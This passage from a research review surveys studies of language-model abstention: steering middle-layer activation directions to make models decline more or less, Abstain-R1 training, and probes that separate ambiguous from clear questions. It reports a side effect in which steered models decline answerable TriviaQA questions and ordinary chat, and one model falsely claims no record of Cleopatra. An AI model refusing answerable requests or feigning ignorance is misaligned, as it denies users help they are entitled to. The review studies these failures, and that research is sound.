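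Pushing the middle layers of Qwen3-4B in this way made it decline more often. The model normally gave a confident wrong answer when asked when "the bill" was introduced to the Pledge of Allegiance. With the push, it replied that there had been several bills and requested clarification about which one the user meant. Pushing in the opposite direction made it decline less often, and pushing in random directions had no clear effect.

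The choice of examples again mattered, even with the number fixed at 64 pairs. Directions had weaker effects throughout when they were computed from unrelated sets of questions rather than from pairs that differ in one detail. But even the better directions also made the model decline more of the answerable questions.

In *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for one direction common to three kinds of unanswerable question: questions about passages that don't contain the answer, math problems that can't be solved, and questions with false premises. The directions for the three kinds were similar but far from identical. A single shared direction accounted for 55% to 67% of their combined squared length, compared with 33% for three completely unrelated directions and 100% for three identical ones.

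Pushing three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters along the shared direction raised abstention from at most 44% to between 88% and 98% on questions that were ambiguous, subjective or dependent on the date. This does not fully solve the problem of undecided cases, because abstention also rose to around 90% on TriviaQA, where every question has an answer and the models had been answering. It also rose in ordinary conversation, where there was nothing to be uncertain about.

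Some responses were false. When asked who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony, the Llama model replied that there was no record of such a person, although the answer is Cleopatra. Lim and colleagues leave open whether the direction is specific to abstention or makes a model withhold answers in general.

Models can therefore already decline to answer, and a developer can trigger this behaviour with very little data, but they may not reliably decline in the right cases. Abstain-R1's training improved this, raising the gap in the table by 57 points, but the larger models had similar gaps without such training.

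Ambiguity may be especially hard to recognise. Itai and colleagues compared the distance between the two halves of their pairs in the model's activations with the spread within each half. In the middle layers, questions about invented things separated clearly from questions about real ones, but ambiguous questions did not separate this way from unambiguous ones. The researchers suggest that the two questions in each ambiguous pair may be too similar, often differing by only a word. A deployed model would face the same difficulty, because a user's ambiguous question may also differ from a clear one by only a word.

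### From one kind of undecided case to another

There is only weak evidence that training a model on examples with missing information also teaches it to handle ambiguity. If it did, a developer would need only one small set of examples.

Abstain-R1 improved much less on two collections that its developers had not used in training than on their own test, Abstain-Test. Training raised the share of unanswerable questions it declined from 9% to 68% on Abstain-Test, but only from 30% to 40% on Abstain-QA and from 82% to 91% on SelfAware. The gain on SelfAware was smaller partly because the untrained model had less room to improve. That doesn't explain the small gain on Abstain-QA, where the trained model still answered 60% of the questions it should have declined. Liang and colleagues did not test ambiguous wording.

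Hager and colleagues tested more directly whether learning about ambiguity helps with missing knowledge. If it does, ambiguous questions could make up for the shortage of mistakes to train on, because they are easy to produce. The researchers trained probes on 1,000 labelled examples from AmbigQA to tell ambiguous from clear questions, then used the probes to predict whether models would get hard science questions right. The Brier score improved in 8 of 12 cases, but mostly because the probes were less confident. When the probes ran after the model had answered, AUROC fell in 5 of 6 cases. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU-Pro, it fell from 0.74 to 0.56, not far above chance.

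This suggests that a model represents "the question is unclear" and "I don't know the answer" differently. However, some of the loss may come from the change of format, because the ordinary probes had trained on multiple-choice questions, like the science questions, and AmbigQA questions are open-ended.

Results from Itai and colleagues support the same conclusion. The directions they found for ambiguity and missing knowledge had a cosine similarity of 0.16, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Two random directions in this model would rarely exceed 0.04, so the overlap is real but small. It was enough that pushing the model against the ambiguity direction reduced abstention on questions about invented things. A little of what a model learns about one kind of case may therefore carry over to the other, particularly its general willingness to decline. But training can also affect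 different kinds of cases in opposite ways. The first stage of Tülu 3's post-training raised abstention in most scenarios but lowered it when a question lacked information.

None of these experiments trained a model on questions on which competent people disagree, and their methods might not suit such questions. Abstain-R1's reward accepts only "I don't know" when a question has no single answer. For a disputed skin lesion, that response would hide how the specialists' opinions were split.
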